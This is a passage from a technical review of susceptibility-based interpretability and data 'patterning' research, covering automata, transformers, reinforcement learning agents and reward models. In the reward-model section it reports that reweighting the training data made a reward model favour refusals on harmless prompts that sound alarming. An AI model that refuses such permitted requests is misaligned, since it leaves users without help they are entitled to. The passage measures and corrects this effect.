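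Their other theorem concerns symmetry. The automaton above treats A like 0 and B like 1, so exchanging those symbols throughout the table leaves the program unchanged. The response of AB to the entry for A in the start state therefore equals the response of 01 to the entry for 0 in the start state. In general, if relabelling the symbols and states leaves the program unchanged, the corresponding permutation of rows and columns leaves the response matrix unchanged, because the relabelling maps the loss landscape onto itself. The theorem also requires that the relabelling leave the input distribution, the prior and the simulation of the noisy machine unchanged.

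Symmetry provides a check on the sampling that is not available for language models. For this automaton, the part of the estimated matrix that violated the symmetry made up 4 per cent of the matrix's total squared size. The exact figure is zero, so the 4 per cent is sampling error. By comparison, a relabelling that also exchanges s₁ and s₂, and so changes this program, gave 30 per cent. The check would miss a bias that affects equivalent entries equally, such as the bias from a constant step size.

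### Results for 38,019 automata

About 30.5 billion automata fit this design, and 18,980,499 of them classify all 28 strings correctly in five steps. Many of these differ only in entries that no test string uses. Counting each set of such duplicates once leaves 38,019 automata.

Snikkers and colleagues measure how far an automaton is from path-separable by the share of all intermediate steps at which it is on the wrong side for the string's eventual outcome. They weight the strings by frequency and use the division into sides that makes this share smallest. The measure is zero for path-separable automata. They compute it by running the programs without noise, so it does not depend on the sampling.

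The ranks agreed with this measure in all 38,019 cases. Every path-separable automaton had a division for which both blocks had rank 2 or less, and no other automaton did. The rank of a single block was less reliable, because with s₁ on the accept side and s₂ on the reject side, the block for rejected strings had rank 2 for most automata whether or not the division separated their paths.

For path-separable automata, the perfect agreement was guaranteed in advance. The estimator has the same algebraic form as the exact formula, so their estimates satisfy the rank bound of 2 however poor the samples are. Nothing guarantees that the other automata exceed the bound. Noise alone could push a rank above 2, but the third singular value would then be small. In the blocks that exceeded the bound, it was typically about half the largest, which is much too big for noise.

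The ranks differ because some strings use an entry and others don't. One could find this out more simply by changing each entry in turn and recording which strings' losses change. The result shows that the response matrix preserves this information, but not that susceptibilities are needed to find it.

PCA recovered several known features without labels. Snikkers and colleagues turned each matrix into a list of 420 numbers and applied PCA to all the automata together. The first principal component had a correlation of −0.97 with the path-separation measure and 0.84 with the average time an automaton takes to reach a final state. The next two components corresponded to the symmetries. Exchanging the two alphabets reversed the sign of the third component, while exchanging both the alphabets and s₁ and s₂ reversed the sign of the second. Reflecting an automaton's position in this way typically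 put it 0.06 or 0.07 from its relabelled counterpart, compared with a typical distance of 1.42 between two random automata.

A linear classifier trained on the standardised matrices made no errors in identifying which unseen automata were path-separable. It also distinguished the six possible values of the measure with 99 per cent accuracy, with each value weighted equally.

In a UMAP plot, the path-separable automata form one large cluster. By trial and error, Snikkers and colleagues found rules about the table that explain the finer groups. The main division, for instance, depends on whether the automaton stays in the start state on B and 1. They looked for these rules after seeing the clusters, so the match is weaker evidence than the rank test. The clusters also depend on the inverse temperature. Below about 17, some nearly separable automata mix with the separable ones. Some finer groups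 appear only at 1,000 and were not visible at 30, the value used in the main experiments.

The most serious problem is a disagreement between samplers. On one automaton, Snikkers and colleagues compared their sampler with NUTS, a slower method that corrects for the errors of finite steps. They scored how closely the two samplers agreed on the patterns of similarity between inputs, with 1 meaning identical patterns. The score was at least 0.988 with a prior that does not favour near-certain entries, but 0.49 with the prior used in the experiments. That is within the range of 0.4 to 0.6 they found between path-separable and non-separable automata in their worked examples.

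That prior is also difficult for NUTS, so it is unclear which sampler is wrong. A bias that is consistent across automata could leave the classification intact, so the recovered features are real even if the estimates are inaccurate. But successful classification does not show that the estimates are close to the true susceptibilities.

The automata are also easier to analyse than a neural network. The loss has no batch noise, the program is at an exact minimum, and each component is a natural unit of the program, whereas an attention head may not be a natural unit of its network.

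### Transformers that learn physical systems

Researchers know the laws that generate physical data but not how a network represents them. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) studies two simulated systems, percolation and colliding particles. In both, the observable is the loss on a dataset, and the perturbation changes a physical quantity instead of mixing in another collection of text.

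Percolation concerns whether a connected path of occupied sites runs from the bottom of a grid to the top when each site is occupied with probability h. Hitchcock and colleagues trained a transformer with 15 million weights only on 16 by 16 grids that had such a path. The transformer received h as an input and learned to predict the sites one at a time, row by row from the bottom. In the training data, h ranged evenly from 0.35 to 0.6.

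Raising h makes grids with more occupied sites more common. If N(x) is the number of occupied sites in grid x, the probability of x changes in proportion to N(x) minus its average. Putting this into the covariance formula gives

χ(h) = −[1/(h(1 − h))] · Cov_w[φ, Cov_x(N(x), ℓ(x, w))].

The inner covariance is taken over grids and measures whether a given network predicts fuller grids worse. The outer covariance is taken over weights near the checkpoint. The observable φ is the loss on grids with the chosen value of h.

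They estimated χ(h) separately for each h, using a posterior based on the loss at that h alone. The network had trained on the whole range of h, so each response describes a different data distribution from the training distribution. The checkpoint need not minimize the loss at a single h, so the observable can have a slope there. The response can then include the ordinary first-order effect, which vanishes for the component loss at a minimum.

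This may explain why the overall response showed little about percolation. The response was negative for h below about 0.475, the middle of the training range, and positive above it. It shrank toward zero during training. Hitchcock and colleagues interpret this as the network first fitting the middle of the range and then becoming accurate across all of it. A network trained on any similar mixture might show the same pattern.

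To isolate percolation, they counted only the losses at critical sites. A site is critical if, given the sites that the network has already seen, it must be occupied for a path to exist. This response was positive at every h and larger at small h. They concluded that sparse grids are better for learning percolation and tested this by retraining the network on data weighted toward small or large h. They then gave each network the bottom eight rows of a grid, had it fill in the rest, and measured the height of the tallest connected cluster. Networks learned to complete paths sooner when the weighting favored sparse grids and later when it favored fuller ones.

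This is a successful prediction about ordinary training, and few studies of susceptibilities have tested such predictions. But it concerns only the direction of the effect, which the physics also suggests. A sparse grid has fewer alternative routes, so more of the sites on its path should be critical. Counting critical sites at each h would have been a natural comparison, and it needs no trained network.

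Hitchcock and colleagues compared the response with three other measurements. The loss did not rise or fall steadily with h, and the size of its gradient was noisy. The third measurement, the product of the loss gradient at a given h and the gradient at critical sites, shows whether training on one would help the other. It ranked the values of h consistently but changed sign twice while the network was learning percolation. Because it also needs no posterior sampling, susceptibilities have only a modest advantage here.

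In percolation on an infinite grid, paths appear abruptly when h reaches about 0.593. This well-known threshold lies within the range studied, but Hitchcock and colleagues saw nothing unusual in the responses near it. They suggest that the grid was too small, since a true threshold exists only in the limit of infinite size, and they had not designed the experiment to look for one.

The other system consists of 64 discs falling and colliding in a box. A transformer with 433,000 weights predicts their positions and velocities a short time later. In this architecture, only the attention heads pass information between discs, so the model must use them to predict collisions.

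This system has no natural parameter like h, so Hitchcock and colleagues created one by weighting each state x by exp(hψ(x)), where ψ(x) is the total force of all collisions in that state. A small positive h makes states with strong collisions more common. The formula again contains an inner covariance, now between ψ and the loss.

They varied all the attention heads together as one component. Early in training, the response was positive, meaning more collisions would raise the average loss. It became negative at about the time the network's error on colliding discs fell rapidly. The response of the whole network stayed flat.

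The susceptibility revealed when a known capability appeared, in a part of the network that had to be involved, but it did not identify which heads were responsible. Hitchcock and colleagues did not systematically test how the results depend on the sampler's settings, although they chose those settings based on how the loss behaved, not on the susceptibilities.

### An agent that generates its own data

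A reinforcement learning agent learns from the rewards its actions bring. Those actions also determine what it sees next, so its data changes with its weights and there is no fixed data distribution to perturb. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) proposed varying the reward or the starting situations instead. In *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) varied the starting situations.

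They replace the loss with the regret, which is the highest expected reward that any policy in the model could achieve minus the agent's expected reward. The perturbation makes one starting state s slightly more common:

Λ_h = (1 − h)Λ + hδ_s,

where Λ is the original distribution of starting states and δ_s always gives s. What happens after the start still depends on the agent's weights. Expected reward is an average over starting states, so the covariance formula carries over. To estimate the regret for different weights, the method can reuse recorded episodes, giving more weight to those whose actions the new weights make more probable.

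The environment is an 11 by 11 grid in which a mouse looks for cheese and gets more reward for finding it sooner. In the main experiments, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40 per cent of episodes and in a random position in the rest. The network has six components: three convolutional blocks that process the image of the grid, then two fully connected layers, and finally a policy layer that chooses the action.

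Earlier work had shown that training passes through three phases. At first the mouse moves up or left at random, whatever it sees. Then it heads for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it can. Finally it goes straight to the cheese, wherever it is.

The responses matched this history. The convolutional blocks accounted for only 1.2 per cent of the variance in the first phase, as expected for an agent that ignores its input, but dominated in the second. In both phases, the large responses came mainly from starting positions below the cheese, to its right, or both, from which the agent can reach it by moving up and left.

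If the mouse almost never reaches the cheese from some position, small changes to its policy barely affect the regret there. The first-phase pattern follows from the rewards in this way, so an agent that couldn't see the grid at all would show it too. Elliott and colleagues therefore read too much into the pattern when they describe it as a latent "understanding" of the environment.

In the first phase, a few positions unexpectedly had much larger responses than the other positions from which the mouse normally misses the cheese. In these few, the cheese is next to the top-left corner and the mouse starts along the adjoining wall, so its usual path ends one step from the cheese. Elliott and colleagues removed these positions from the training data. As a control, they removed the mirror-image positions near the opposite corner.

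| Training data | Runs | Reached the final phase by checkpoint 5,000 | Reached it by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 105 | 35.2% | 91.4% |
| Positions near the top-left corner removed | 100 | 18.0% | 67.0% |
| Mirror-image positions removed | 100 | 37.0% | 89.0% |

The susceptibilities had picked out data that matters for later learning, but the explanation may not involve the network's internal structure. These positions are near misses, where a small accidental change of direction earns a reward and teaches the mouse to look for cheese outside the corner. The mirror-image positions are not near misses for a mouse that moves up and left. A better control would remove other positions where the early policy almost succeeds.

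### Do similar actions use different algorithms?

Early in the final phase, the starting positions split into two clusters. Positions that the corner-seeking policy already handled had small responses, and the others had large positive responses, even though the agent now performed almost equally well from both. Elliott and colleagues suggest that the network keeps a simple routine for the old cases and adds a more complex one for the new cases.

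They found a similar division in agents whose cheese was always placed at random. In 79 per cent of 101 runs, one or two of the four straight directions from cheese to mouse had distinctly lower responses, although nothing in this environment favours one direction over another. The directions varied between runs. When 20 per cent of the training episodes started with the mouse directly to the right of the cheese, that direction alone stood out in 60 of 100 runs. When 30 per cent did, it alone stood out in 77 of 100. Without this change, it alone stood out in about 15 per cent of runs.

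Nobody knew whether these agents had separate routines, so the idea needed an independent test. Elliott and colleagues used activation steering, which changes a network's behaviour by adding a chosen pattern to its internal activity. They recorded the activity in one layer, moved the cheese to the opposite side of the mouse, and recorded it again. They then added increasing multiples of the difference between the two recordings until the mouse no longer preferred to move toward the real cheese. They reasoned that if a direction has its own specialised routine, changing the mouse's choice should take more steering.

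In the second fully connected layer, the directions that stood out in the responses were harder to steer in 76 per cent of runs, far more than chance would explain. The last convolutional block and the other fully connected layer gave similar results. The second convolutional block showed no clear difference, and the first showed a small difference the other way.

Elliott and colleagues also computed the average regret for each direction over weights sampled from the full posterior. It correlated with the susceptibilities at 0.77 for uniformly trained agents and 0.87 for those in the main experiments. This check is less independent, because a component's susceptibility already contains this average as one of its terms, multiplied by the component's own average excess regret, so some correlation is built in.

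The steering results also conflict with the proposed explanation. In agents that trained with the cheese in the corner half of the time, positions to the right of the cheese and below it were harder to steer in nearly all runs, including the 63 of 104 in which the susceptibilities did not single out those directions. The steering difference at the end of training was also larger in agents that had skipped the corner-seeking phase (0.30) than in agents that had gone through it (0.18). If the difference were left over from that phase, it should have been smaller in the agents that skipped it.

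The two measurements also diverge over time. During the final phase, the clusters of responses moved together while the policy barely changed, which Elliott and colleagues interpret as the network merging its separate routines. The steering difference did not shrink correspondingly. Much of the convergence may reflect a general decline in the size of the responses, which fell about sevenfold on average. The distance between the clusters fell almost steadily (rank correlation with training time −0.96), but much less steadily when divided by the spread within the clusters (−0.52). Deciding whether the network ever had two routines would require tracing how it computes its actions from each group of positions.

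## Choosing training data to change internal structure

In the experiments on percolation and on the cheese-seeking mouse, researchers inspected the responses, guessed which data mattered and retrained to test the guess. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, ICML 2026) instead calculates which change in the data should produce a desired change in the network.

### From data to structural coordinates and back

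Take a set of observables, such as the component losses of sixteen attention heads. For any data distribution q, each observable has a posterior average, and the list of averages

μ(q) = (⟨φ₁⟩, …, ⟨φ_H⟩)

gives the network's structural coordinates. As Elliott and Murfet explain, the response matrix is the derivative of this map from data to coordinates, up to a constant factor. Let X_jk be the susceptibility of observable j to training example k, so that observables are now the rows and examples the columns. If dq_k is a small change in the probability of example k, then

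dμ = nβ X dq.

Interpretability uses this equation forwards, from data to structure. Patterning fixes a target dμ* and solves for dq. With sixteen heads and millions of tokens there are far more unknowns than equations, so many changes in the data would have the same first-order effect. The usual choice is the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse X†, which gives

dq = (1/nβ) X† dμ*.

This is the solution with the smallest sum of squared changes. If no change in the data reaches the target exactly, it gives the smallest change that comes as close as possible.

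The singular value decomposition of X shows how the inversion works. It writes X as a sum of terms σ_α u_α v_αᵀ, where u_α is a pattern across components, v_α is a pattern across examples and σ_α is the strength of the link between them. Shifting the data along v_α moves the coordinates along u_α by σ_α times the size of the shift, so a movement of size 1 requires a shift of 1/σ_α. For any other target, the pseudo-inverse splits the target into the patterns u_α, divides each part by its σ_α and adds up the patterns v_α with the resulting weights. No small change in the data can produce a target at right angles to every u_α with a non-zero σ_α.

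When the observables are component losses, the raw estimates for each head also contain an unknown positive factor. Someone who sets a target for several heads at once can therefore expect each head to change in the right direction, but cannot know the relative sizes of the changes.

### Why small singular values cause trouble

Suppose two heads respond to two small groups of tokens, and the true response matrix has rows (1.0, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.0). The heads respond almost alike, as they do in the small transformer. The singular values are 1.9 for their shared response and 0.1 for the contrast between them. With nβ set to 1, raising both coordinates by 1 requires increasing each group's weight by only 0.53. Raising one coordinate by 1 and lowering the other by 1 requires changing the groups' weights by +10 and −10.

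The second solution is very sensitive to errors in the matrix. The table shows what happens if the diagonal entries are right but the estimate of the off-diagonal entries is slightly off.

| Estimate of the 0.9 entries | Smaller singular value | Pseudo-inverse solution | Its true effect | Ridge solution | Its true effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 (exact) | 0.10 | (10, −10) | (1, −1) | (5, −5) | (0.5, −0.5) |
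| 0.95 | 0.05 | (20, −20) | (2, −2) | (4, −4) | (0.4, −0.4) |
| 1.02 | 0.02 | (−50, 50) | (−5, 5) | (−1.9, 1.9) | (−0.19, 0.19) |

An error of 0.05 doubles the effect, and an error of 0.12 produces five times the intended effect in the wrong direction. The ridge solution limits the damage by replacing X† with

Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix and λ is a positive number that the researcher chooses, here 0.01. In the singular value decomposition, this changes each factor 1/σ to σ/(σ² + λ), which never exceeds 1/(2√λ), or 5 in the example. Large singular values are hardly affected. The price is that the ridge solution reaches only half the target even when the matrix is exact, and it cannot correct a wrong sign.

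Elliott and Murfet show that their consistency result for the response matrix extends to the ridge solution for any fixed λ, but not to the pseudo-inverse, which can jump when a singular value reaches zero.

The factor of 20 in the example is realistic. In the original small transformer, the first principal component accounts for 95.75 per cent of the variance and the fifth for 0.24 per cent, so their singular values differ by about that factor. The second component accounts for 2.24 per cent, and its singular value is only about 6.5 times smaller than the first component's, so it is a safer target.

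### Speeding up or preventing induction

Retraining a model on chosen data is a stronger test of susceptibilities than using them to describe the model. If the measurements were only an artefact of the sampler, they would be unlikely to predict the outcome of ordinary training. Researchers can also measure that outcome without susceptibilities.

Wang and Murfet first targeted the second principal component, which separates the heads of the induction circuit from the other heads. Because the target is a single pattern u₂, the solution is the corresponding pattern v₂ and does not depend on the other singular values. They estimated the responses of all sixteen heads to every token in the text from about 4,000 training steps, then computed each token's score on the component. Tokens with strongly negative scores tend to complete repeated pairs.

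They then trained new networks on the same text, going through it several times, for up to about 20,000 steps. In each setting, they multiplied the loss on tokens with scores below −2 by 0, 1, 2 or 4. Tokens with scores above 0 kept a weight of 1, and the weight changed gradually for scores between −2 and 0. They trained four networks per setting, each with a different seed.

| Weight on the selected tokens | Induction heads | Variance on the second component (one run) |
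|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none form | 0.98% |
| 1 | Usually one, sometimes two | 2.96% |
| 2 | Form earlier, with higher scores | 2.88% |
| 4 | Form earlier, with higher scores; often three | 2.16% |

The head counts come from the standard test with repeated random sequences, so they do not depend on the sampler. Previous-token heads in the first layer showed a similar pattern, so both halves of the circuit responded to the same change in the data. The variance figures add less because they do not track the circuit's strength. They fall when induction is suppressed but do not rise when it is amplified.

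Setting the weight to 0 also changed the network's responses to word endings, parts of words, numbers and opening brackets. The unmodified weighting gave the lowest loss on the original text, and removing the selected tokens gave the highest.

The main weakness is that the result is easy to predict without a response matrix. If the tokens that complete repeated pairs no longer count towards the loss, copying reduces the loss much less. A researcher could find nearly the same tokens with a rule that selects repeated but otherwise uncommon pairs. Wang and Murfet do not report a comparison with such a rule, or with random reweighting. Estimating the susceptibilities also took about 500 times as much computation as training the network. The experiment is good evidence that the second component picks out data that matters for induction, but it does not show that finding this data requires susceptibilities.

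### Removing one fin and growing another

Wang and Murfet ran two preliminary checks on the spacing fin, the group of spaces and newlines that stands out on the map of the small transformer's responses. They edited the text by hand, using the map as a guide, and did not calculate any weights.

To stunt the fin, they replaced every run of spaces with a single space, and every run of spaces ending in newlines with a single newline. In a network trained on this text, the tokens that had formed the fin were spread out near one end of the map. The network did slightly worse than the original on ordinary text but about equally well on the edited text, which suggests that it was worse mainly on long runs of spaces.

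To grow a new fin, the researchers changed each closing curly bracket in the training data, with probability one half, into a run of 1 to 50 such brackets. The retrained network's map had a second fin, ordered by the number of preceding brackets. The network's loss on the original text was almost unchanged.

Growing a fin is a more informative check than destroying one, because almost any damage to a network could destroy a fin. But the second map also used the edited text, which contains long runs of brackets that the original text lacks. Mapping the original network's responses to the edited text would show how much of the new fin comes from training and how much from the tokens on the map.

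### Choosing between two algorithms

A more demanding experiment uses a task from earlier work by Li and colleagues. A transformer reads up to 40 round brackets and decides whether they are correctly nested. The training set leaves out every wrongly nested sequence with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, such as "))((". A network can therefore fit the training data perfectly either by checking the nesting or by just comparing the two counts. Testing a network on the omitted sequences shows which rule it has learned, because only the counting rule accepts them.

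Singular learning theory suggests how data might favour one rule. If two solutions fit the data equally well, the ordinary posterior prefers the one with the lower local learning coefficient (LLC), by odds of roughly n to the power of the difference. With 200,000 training examples, a difference of 0.5 gives odds of about 450 to 1. Wang and Murfet therefore looked for examples that would raise the LLC of one solution relative to the other. The structural coordinates are the average excess losses near the two solutions, with all the weights free to vary. If the two rows of the response matrix have equal length, the pseudo-inverse gives each example a weight change proportional to

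χ(counting) − χ(nesting)

when the aim is to favour nesting, and the opposite when the aim is to favour counting.

They took 30 of Li and colleagues' trained networks and estimated each one's response to 1,024 training examples. They averaged the responses of the three networks closest to the nesting rule and the three closest to the counting rule, then looked at the examples where the two averages differed most. Two types stood out:

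- "Almost nested" sequences are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end, as in "(())))". They had higher susceptibilities in nesting networks.
- "Almost equal" sequences have two more brackets of one kind than the other, and closing brackets tend to run ahead of opening ones, as in "))((()))". They had higher susceptibilities in counting networks.

Both rules reject both types of sequence, so adding them gives the network no evidence about which rule is right. Wang and Murfet generated thousands of each type and used them to replace some of the 100,000 incorrect sequences in the training set. They trained 100 networks on each version of the training set, using 10 seeds and 10 orderings of the data.

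| Training set | Incorrect sequences removed | Sequences added | Mean accuracy on the omitted sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | None | 0.310 |
| More almost-nested | 36,600 | 18,300, two copies each | 0.004 |
| More almost-equal | 67,100 | 19,000, four copies each | 0.497 |

Both shifts were in the predicted direction. All 100 networks learned to count when the training data contained more almost-nested sequences. This is the most impressive result in *Patterning*, because the choice of data is much less obvious than in the induction experiment and changes how the networks behave on inputs they never saw in training.

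The results only partly supported the explanation. Wang and Murfet measured the LLCs of 15 of the original networks on each training set. As planned, almost-nested sequences raised the LLC of nesting networks and left that of counting networks nearly unchanged. Almost-equal sequences should have raised the LLC of counting networks, but they lowered the LLC of all the networks. It fell more for nesting networks, so the relative change still favoured nesting.

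Wang and Murfet suggest that the data changed too much for a linear forecast. Another possible reason is that a susceptibility and the change in the LLC can have opposite signs at a degenerate minimum, even when the change in the data is small.

The procedure is also limited because it needs trained models of both the wanted and the unwanted solution. For the almost-equal type, the most extreme examples were correctly nested sequences that the researchers could not interpret, so they used the most extreme incorrect ones. They also compared the new training sets only with the original. Adding the same number of other, hand-picked near misses instead would show how much the susceptibilities contributed.

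### Reducing style bias in reward models

*Patterning in Practice*, published in September 2026, applies the method to a practical problem in a reward model, a network about 3,000 times larger. A reward model scores responses to a prompt, and developers use the scores to train language models. The reward model learns from pairs of responses, one of which people or other models preferred, by minimising the loss −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻), where r⁺ and r⁻ are the scores of the preferred and rejected responses and σ is the logistic function. Reward models tend to overrate long and heavily formatted responses. In public datasets, the longer response is preferred in 56 to 63 per cent of pairs, and training amplifies this imbalance.

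The benchmark RM-Bench measures the bias by presenting correct and incorrect responses in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. The correct response is more elaborate in the Easy split, the styles match in Normal, and the incorrect response is more elaborate in Hard. A model that relies on style does well on Easy and badly on Hard.

Wang, Donoway and Murfet used the losses on these three splits as observables. They trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B, sampled weights around it and estimated the response of each loss to each of 74,508 training pairs. Their target raised the Easy loss and lowered the Normal and Hard losses, in the proportions 2, −1 and −2. The weight of pair j was

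ρ_j = 1 + α(X† dμ*)_j,

with the strength α and the target chosen by trying several combinations. About 5 per cent of the weights were negative. For those pairs the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected responses and used the absolute value, which only approximates a negative weight. A second version used fifteen losses, one for each split in each of five subject areas. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over five seeds. RewardBench 2 is a separate benchmark.

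| Training weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| From three losses | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| From fifteen losses | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

With three losses, Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points (standard error 1.2), and the gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 45 points to 17. But Easy accuracy fell by 14.0 points and Normal accuracy by 1.5, so the model relied less on style without getting better at judging content.

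The closest published alternative is SteerRM, which uses sparse autoencoders to find formatting features and suppresses them while the reward model runs. Its largest gain on Hard was 10.3 points in its main set-up, and 13.2 when its developers used samples from RM-Bench to find the features. The two methods were tested on different reward models, so the results show only that their gains are in the same range. SteerRM needs no training, whereas estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on B200 GPUs. Collecting better data is much more effective than either method. A model with 8 billion weights, trained on 26 million curated pairs, scores 86.5 per cent on Hard.

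The worst side effect was on prompts that sound alarming but are harmless, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, where the correct response is to help and the incorrect one is to refuse. Accuracy on the Easy version of these prompts fell from 96.3 to 52.2 per cent. The researchers traced most of the drop to 2,112 training pairs in which people had rejected a short refusal in favour of a much longer answer. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, and more than a quarter had a negative weight, so training on those pairs now rewarded refusals. Resetting all 2,112 weights to 1 reduced the drop from 44.1 points to 13.3 and preserved the gain on the Hard version. The version with fifteen losses also avoided most of the drop, but lost more accuracy on RewardBench 2.

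This diagnosis is a strength of the method, because each weight belongs to a particular training pair that someone can read. The headline gains are less certain, because the researchers took both the target and the main test from RM-Bench and consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings. They also acknowledge that the changes were far too large for the linear theory to predict their size. They used the calculation to choose the direction of the changes and set the strength by trial and error.

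The experiment is also less directly about internal structure than its predecessor. Its observables are losses on benchmark questions and don't involve attention heads or other components, so each susceptibility is a form of Bayesian influence function. Success is evidence that posterior covariances can guide the choice of data, but the experiment doesn't test whether a response matrix identifies modules.

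The weights also raised Hard accuracy in models for which nobody had estimated susceptibilities, by 16.0 points in Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 in Gemma 2 27B, but by only 2.8 in Llama 3.1 8B. One set of susceptibility estimates can therefore serve several models. The transfer also suggests that the weights mainly capture which pairs encourage a preference for style, a property that related models share, rather than something particular to one network.

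### Does training follow the posterior?

All these calculations predict changes in a posterior average, but the experiments retrain networks by gradient descent, which does not sample from a posterior. The order of the data can also affect what a network learns, but it does not affect the posterior.

The bracket task gives a reason to doubt that training runs follow the posterior. On the original training set, some runs learned nesting and more learned counting, and a mean accuracy of 0.31 suggests odds of very roughly 2 to 1. The posterior odds should be far more lopsided unless the two LLCs are almost equal or smaller terms in the formula compensate. Li and colleagues also found that the proportions depend on the random initialisation, which does not affect the posterior.

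Wang and Murfet accept that the link between training and the posterior is a hypothesis. They cite some theoretical and empirical support for it, and argue that their own results are further evidence, since interventions derived from the posterior had the predicted effects under ordinary training. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, similarly treat the posterior as an idealised model of learning whose predictions researchers must test on networks trained in the usual way.

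That is a reasonable way to use an idealisation, but the results so far support only a weak version of the hypothesis. Giving an example more weight adds more of its gradient to the training updates, whether or not the network behaves like a sample from a posterior. Many theories of training would therefore predict the same direction of change. Only the sizes of the changes could provide evidence for the posterior in particular, and none of these experiments compares predicted sizes with actual ones.

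The effect of a training example can also reverse during training. Lee and colleagues trained a small linear network to learn the features of various animals and plants, and estimated how strongly each item influenced the others throughout training. Giving "dog" more weight helped the network learn "sparrow" while it was separating animals from plants, but hindered it later, when it was separating mammals from birds. Retraining without "dog" gave a similar pattern, which supports the posterior estimates. In a further test, briefly removing an item did the most damage when its estimated influence peaked. Weights computed at one checkpoint and applied throughout training cannot reflect such reversals. Wang and Murfet plan to adjust the data during training instead.

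Individual estimates may also be unreliable. *f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and Souray, 2025) reports that an example can look critical under existing methods in one training run and irrelevant in the next. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of reweighting or filtering a language model's data. Patterning may be less affected because it relies on the combined effect of thousands of examples and its main results come from several seeds.

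### Would simpler data selection do as well?

For induction, a method that needs less computation already gives similar results. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) uses the classical influence function, but replaces the usual test loss with a measure of how well a chosen head performs induction, and restricts the calculation to that head's weights. This requires an approximate Hessian but no posterior sampling.

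Researchers tested the method on four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million weights, during the part of training when induction heads form. Removing the most influential samples, at most 10 per cent of the data, delayed or weakened the heads, and repeating those samples made the heads form sooner. Removing or repeating the same number of random samples had almost no effect. Many of the influential samples were highly repetitive text, such as XML, LaTeX or strings of meaningless characters.

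This experiment includes the random control that *Patterning* lacks, and it works in larger models trained on ordinary text. Its effect on the final network was smaller, since the heads eventually reached similar scores whether Chen and colleagues removed or repeated the samples. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet prevented most induction heads from forming, perhaps because they targeted individual tokens throughout training. The two studies used different models and selected different amounts of data, so we can't tell from them which method selects data better.

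A simple rule for reward models is to give less weight to pairs in which the preferred response is longer. The patterning weights tend to follow this rule, with a correlation of −0.23 between a pair's weight and its difference in word count. Wang, Donoway and Murfet tested a length-only rule in a single run.

| Change in accuracy, in points | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
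| Patterning, three losses | −13.6 | −1.3 | +12.2 | −1.5 |
| Length only | −41.3 | −3.3 | +30.0 | −9.4 |

For each point gained on Hard, the length rule lost 1.4 points on Easy and 0.31 on RewardBench 2, while patterning lost 1.1 and 0.12. This favours patterning, but the researchers chose the patterning target after a search, whereas they set the strength of the length rule by a formula and did not tune it. A milder length rule might have lost fewer points for each point gained.

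Susceptibilities could have a clearer advantage where no simple rule exists. Chen and colleagues need a test for the mechanism before they can look for its data, and a length rule requires knowing that length is the problem. A principal component can be computed from the response matrix without labels, and it comes with the data pattern that should change it. But Wang and Murfet have so far used this only on the induction component, whose meaning was already known. A harder test would be to take a component that nobody has interpreted, predict which heads should and should not change, and then reweight the data along it.

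## Whether a response profile identifies a mechanism

Even if a change in the data moved a whole group of attention heads as predicted, the heads might not work together. Wang and colleagues borrow the case for such groups from genetics, where biologists look for genes whose activity rises and falls together across many conditions, since these may share a function. This "guilt by association" is a good way to find candidates. But two heads can respond alike because each handles repeated text separately. Heads that cooperate can also respond differently because they do different parts of the job. To show that a group is a module, researchers need evidence that its members jointly cause something the network does.

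### Susceptibility and ablation

Ablation is the usual source of such evidence, but in the small transformer it agrees little with susceptibilities at the level of single tokens. Baker and colleagues tested heads 0:0 and 1:2 on computer code and mathematics problems. They set each head's output to zero in turn, recorded how much the loss on each token rose, and plotted the rise against the head's susceptibility to that token. The correlation was negligible in all four plots.

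One reading is that susceptibilities carry information that ablation misses. This is possible because ablation removes a head's whole contribution, while a susceptibility depends on small changes to the head's weights. The same difference can make susceptibilities miss effects that ablation detects. Suppose a component has a single weight w, trained to the value w*, and the average loss rises equally on both sides of w*. Suppose each token's loss differs from the average loss by a constant minus s(w − w*), where the slope s varies between tokens and averages to zero. Setting w to zero by ablation then raises a token's loss by sw* more than the average. But every token has a susceptibility of zero, however much ablation affects it, because the average loss is symmetric about w* and so has zero covariance with w − w*.

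Susceptibilities may instead mostly measure something other than a head's causal role, as an example from Baker and colleagues suggests. In a passage of legal text, repeated sequences stand out clearly in the susceptibilities of head 1:4, but not in the effects of ablating it. Head 1:4 is a multigram head, so the ablation result fits a head that plays no part in copying. The susceptibilities probably show the pattern because all sixteen heads respond to repeated sequences in much the same way. This shared response may reflect how easily disturbing the weights degrades a prediction.

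The shared response also makes the correlation a poor test of the small part of the response that differs between heads. In a typical layer 1 head, that part accounts for 0.86 per cent of the variance. Even if it correlated perfectly with the effects of ablation, and the shared part were uncorrelated with them, the overall correlation would be √0.0086, or about 0.09. In layer 0 it would be about 0.22.

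The agreement with ablation is much better for groups of heads. The 2024 study that labelled the heads relied partly on ablation, and the induction component recovers that study's labels in four networks. The differences between heads therefore seem to reflect causal roles to some extent, even if the shared response does not. One could check this by subtracting each token's average over the heads and comparing the remainder with ablation for all sixteen heads, but Baker and colleagues do not report this comparison.

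Ablation is an imperfect standard. Baker and colleagues cite studies of self-repair, in which later layers compensate for a removed component, so ablating it understates what it normally does. This may explain some of the disagreement.

### Structure in the text or in the network

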